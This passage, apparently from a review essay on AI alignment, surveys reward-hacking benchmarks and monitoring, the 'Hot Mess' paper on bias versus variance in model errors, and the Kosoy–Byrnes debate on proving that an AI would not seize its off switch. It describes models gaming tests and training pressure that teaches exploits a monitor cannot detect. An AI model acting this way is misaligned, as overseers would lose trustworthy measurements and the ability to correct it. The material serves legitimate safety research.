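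Later measurements vary just as widely. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports hacking rates from 0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In *SpecBench* (2026), however, Claude Opus 4.5 had a rate of 84 per cent on Kernel-Bench, a set of tasks on speeding up code. GPT-5.1-Codex had the lowest rate of the three models there, at 70.5 per cent, but the largest average gap between its measured and real performance. A model that hacks less often may therefore do more damage each time it hacks.

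The two results for Claude Opus 4.5 are compatible because the tasks and the ways of counting differ. They show that a rate of zero on one test is a poor guide to the rate on another. Gui's tasks were deliberately hard enough to provoke the behaviour, so they can't be used to estimate how often it happens in ordinary use.

Detection is also difficult. METR used two methods to find suspicious runs and had people review the results. When it compared the methods on the same runs, each had missed cases that the other found. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) avoids this problem by planting a known weakness in each of 89 programming environments, so that software can check whether an agent has exploited it.

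Several remedies have had some success:

- Specific instructions may work better than general ones. Gui cites earlier audits in which naming the forbidden sources of answers reduced the behaviour, although cutting off the network did not eliminate it.
- Asking a model to review its own work had mixed results in *SpecBench*. On Kernel-Bench, the average rate was 78.5 per cent without a review. One version of the review lowered it to 59.1 per cent. Another version lowered it to 61.5 per cent at a setting of 0.15 but made no improvement at 0.1 or 0.2. It is hard to see why only the middle setting would work, so part of that reduction may be chance.
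- Changes in training can probably make a large difference. People had reported reward hacking in earlier Claude models, and Gui considers the problem resolved in recent ones.

METR warns against penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it reward hacking, because this also favours exploits that the monitor cannot detect. It cites experiments in which strong training pressure had this effect. A drop in visible reward hacking may therefore mean that the model has stopped exploiting tests or that it has become better at hiding it. METR suggests using the monitor to find weaknesses in the scoring program and then fixing them.

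### Whether greater capability closes the gap

A more capable network makes fewer mistakes about the world and about what people mean, but it is less clear whether it also pursues their objective more closely. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), a better model of the world can even make goal misgeneralisation worse if the agent's learned model of reward has a systematic error.

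Others expect failures of ability and failures of goal to decrease together. A reviewer of *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* predicts that performance will rise smoothly with more computation, data and model capacity, with no clear divide between the two kinds of failure.

Measurements of reward hacking do not consistently support either view. METR had the impression that o3 hacked rewards substantially more often than earlier models, and in *SpecBench* the gap between measured and real performance widened as agents took more steps. But in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, the two Claude models that used no exploits completed 86 and 88 per cent of the tasks, while GPT-4o completed 80 per cent and used exploits in 0.9 per cent. Developers change their training methods between models, so these comparisons cannot isolate the effect of capability.

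Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether models fail in consistent or in random ways. They give a model the same task many times and divide its errors into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has a squared bias of 4 and no variance. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half is right on average but has a variance of 9. If a model consistently pursued a wrong goal, its error would appear as bias. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

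Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models, mostly with at least 30 attempts at each question. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. The share from variance fell with size on easy questions but tended to rise on the hardest ones, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, they trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that minimises a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance. They conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

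In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that in most of the experiments, larger models were as coherent as smaller ones or more so. The measure of incoherence is also the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when both bias and variance fall. If squared bias falls from 4 to 0.1 and variance from 4 to 0.9, the total error falls from 8 to 1, but the share from variance rises from 50 to 90 per cent. RobertM adds that when a small network fails to imitate the minimising program, its bias reflects a lack of ability and not a different goal. One of the researchers, replying on behalf of the group, agrees with some of the criticisms, including that parts of the writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligence.

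The result about longer reasoning is stronger because it holds even among attempts at the same question. But *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that longer attempts might vary more whichever model produced them. A short plausible argument may support only one or two of the possible answers to a question, while longer arguments can support more.

In one of the paper's less disputed findings, Hägele and colleagues used more computation to average several attempts by o4-mini. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, and bias stayed the same. For example, if squared bias is 1 and variance is 3, averaging 32 attempts reduces the total error from 4 to about 1.1, nearly all of it bias. They note that this method is seldom practical for real-world actions, because an agent often cannot undo them and try again.

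They also divide the bias itself:

$$\text{bias} = \text{bias}_{\text{mesa}} + \text{bias}_{\text{spec}}.$$

The first part is the average gap between the model's behaviour and its training objective, and the second is the gap between that training objective and the one its designers intended. Hägele and colleagues worry that, as models become more capable, variance and the first part will shrink towards zero, leaving only the second. Their tasks had clear right answers, so they did not measure this. If they are right, better training would bring a model closer to an ideal agent with a given objective, and mistakes in writing that objective would account for a growing share of its failures.

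### Whether a proof about performance would secure the goal

Vanessa Kosoy, who researches the mathematical theory of learning, hopes to settle such questions by proof. She plans to find an objective on which any nearly optimal agent would be safe, and then prove that a learning algorithm scores nearly optimally on it. A suitable measure is Bayesian regret, the algorithm's regret averaged over the environments in a prior. Since no agent can have negative regret, an algorithm with almost no regret does nearly as well as the ideal Bayesian agent with the same prior.

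In *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, the researcher Steven Byrnes examines this plan, with replies from Kosoy. He considers an argument that an AI would not seize control of its off switch because doing so would lower its score, which would contradict the proof. He cannot point to a flaw in it but suspects that it hides the hard part of the problem.

Kosoy compares the method to cryptography, where a proof that a protocol is secure covers every possible attack without listing them, given its assumptions. The logic of this answer is sound. Suppose expected regret is at most 1 per cent of the available value, and seizing the switch would always lose at least half of that value. Then the AI will seize the switch with a probability of at most 2 per cent, whatever its internal goal.

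Byrnes doubts that anyone could prove such a bound for a powerful algorithm without first solving inner alignment. The problem can arise in two ways. Training may produce a network that contains its own planner, whose goal is only a proxy for the training objective. Or people may program the planner themselves but let it learn its model of the world from data. They must then connect its goal to the right concept in a vast model whose parts have no labels, and the methods for doing this are imperfect.

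A program that only updated a list of probabilities by Bayes' rule might avoid both problems, but Byrnes expects it to remain far below human ability. To help someone invent a better microscope, an AI might have to notice that an unfamiliar branch of mathematics was relevant, decide to study it, and learn which lines of thought were productive. Byrnes argues that such work requires an AI that pursues goals while forming its beliefs, and that such an AI might find it useful to control its off switch.

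Kosoy agrees that a capable AI would have to learn which thoughts are productive, and is trying to include this in the theory. But Kosoy says inner misalignment can still arise in a Bayesian approach, as harmful hypotheses in the prior, like the simulated beings that might manipulate Solomonoff's predictions. Byrnes replies, in effect, that building a good prior is then almost as hard as the whole safety problem.

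Byrnes and Kosoy agree on more than this suggests. Byrnes would also like proofs that an AI's goals are right, and Kosoy uses unusual failures to check whether a model has assumed the problem away. Kosoy starts with strong assumptions and then relaxes them. One early scheme requires the user's most likely action to always be the best one, while a later scheme requires only that the user sometimes takes the best action and never does anything irreversibly bad.

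Kosoy also claims that for any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm, including those that train neural networks, regret relative to some natural prior must vanish as the algorithm gives more weight to the future. Kosoy acknowledges that nobody can yet describe the right prior for neural networks or how quickly the regret vanishes. Until someone can, the theory provides no usable guarantee for a network after finite training.

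Even a proven bound on regret could be too loose. Suppose that the coin is in a random place in 2 per cent of the CoinRun levels in the prior, and at the right-hand end in the rest. The agent in *CoinRun* missed about 41 per cent of randomly placed coins. If it never missed one at the end of a level, and the best possible agent never missed any, its regret would be 0.02 × 0.41, or about 0.8 per cent of the available reward. It would satisfy a bound of 1 per cent, but would lose 41 per cent of the reward if people used it only on levels with randomly placed coins. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2 per cent of training levels, their agents learned to go for it much more often, but a bound of 1 per cent would not have guaranteed this.
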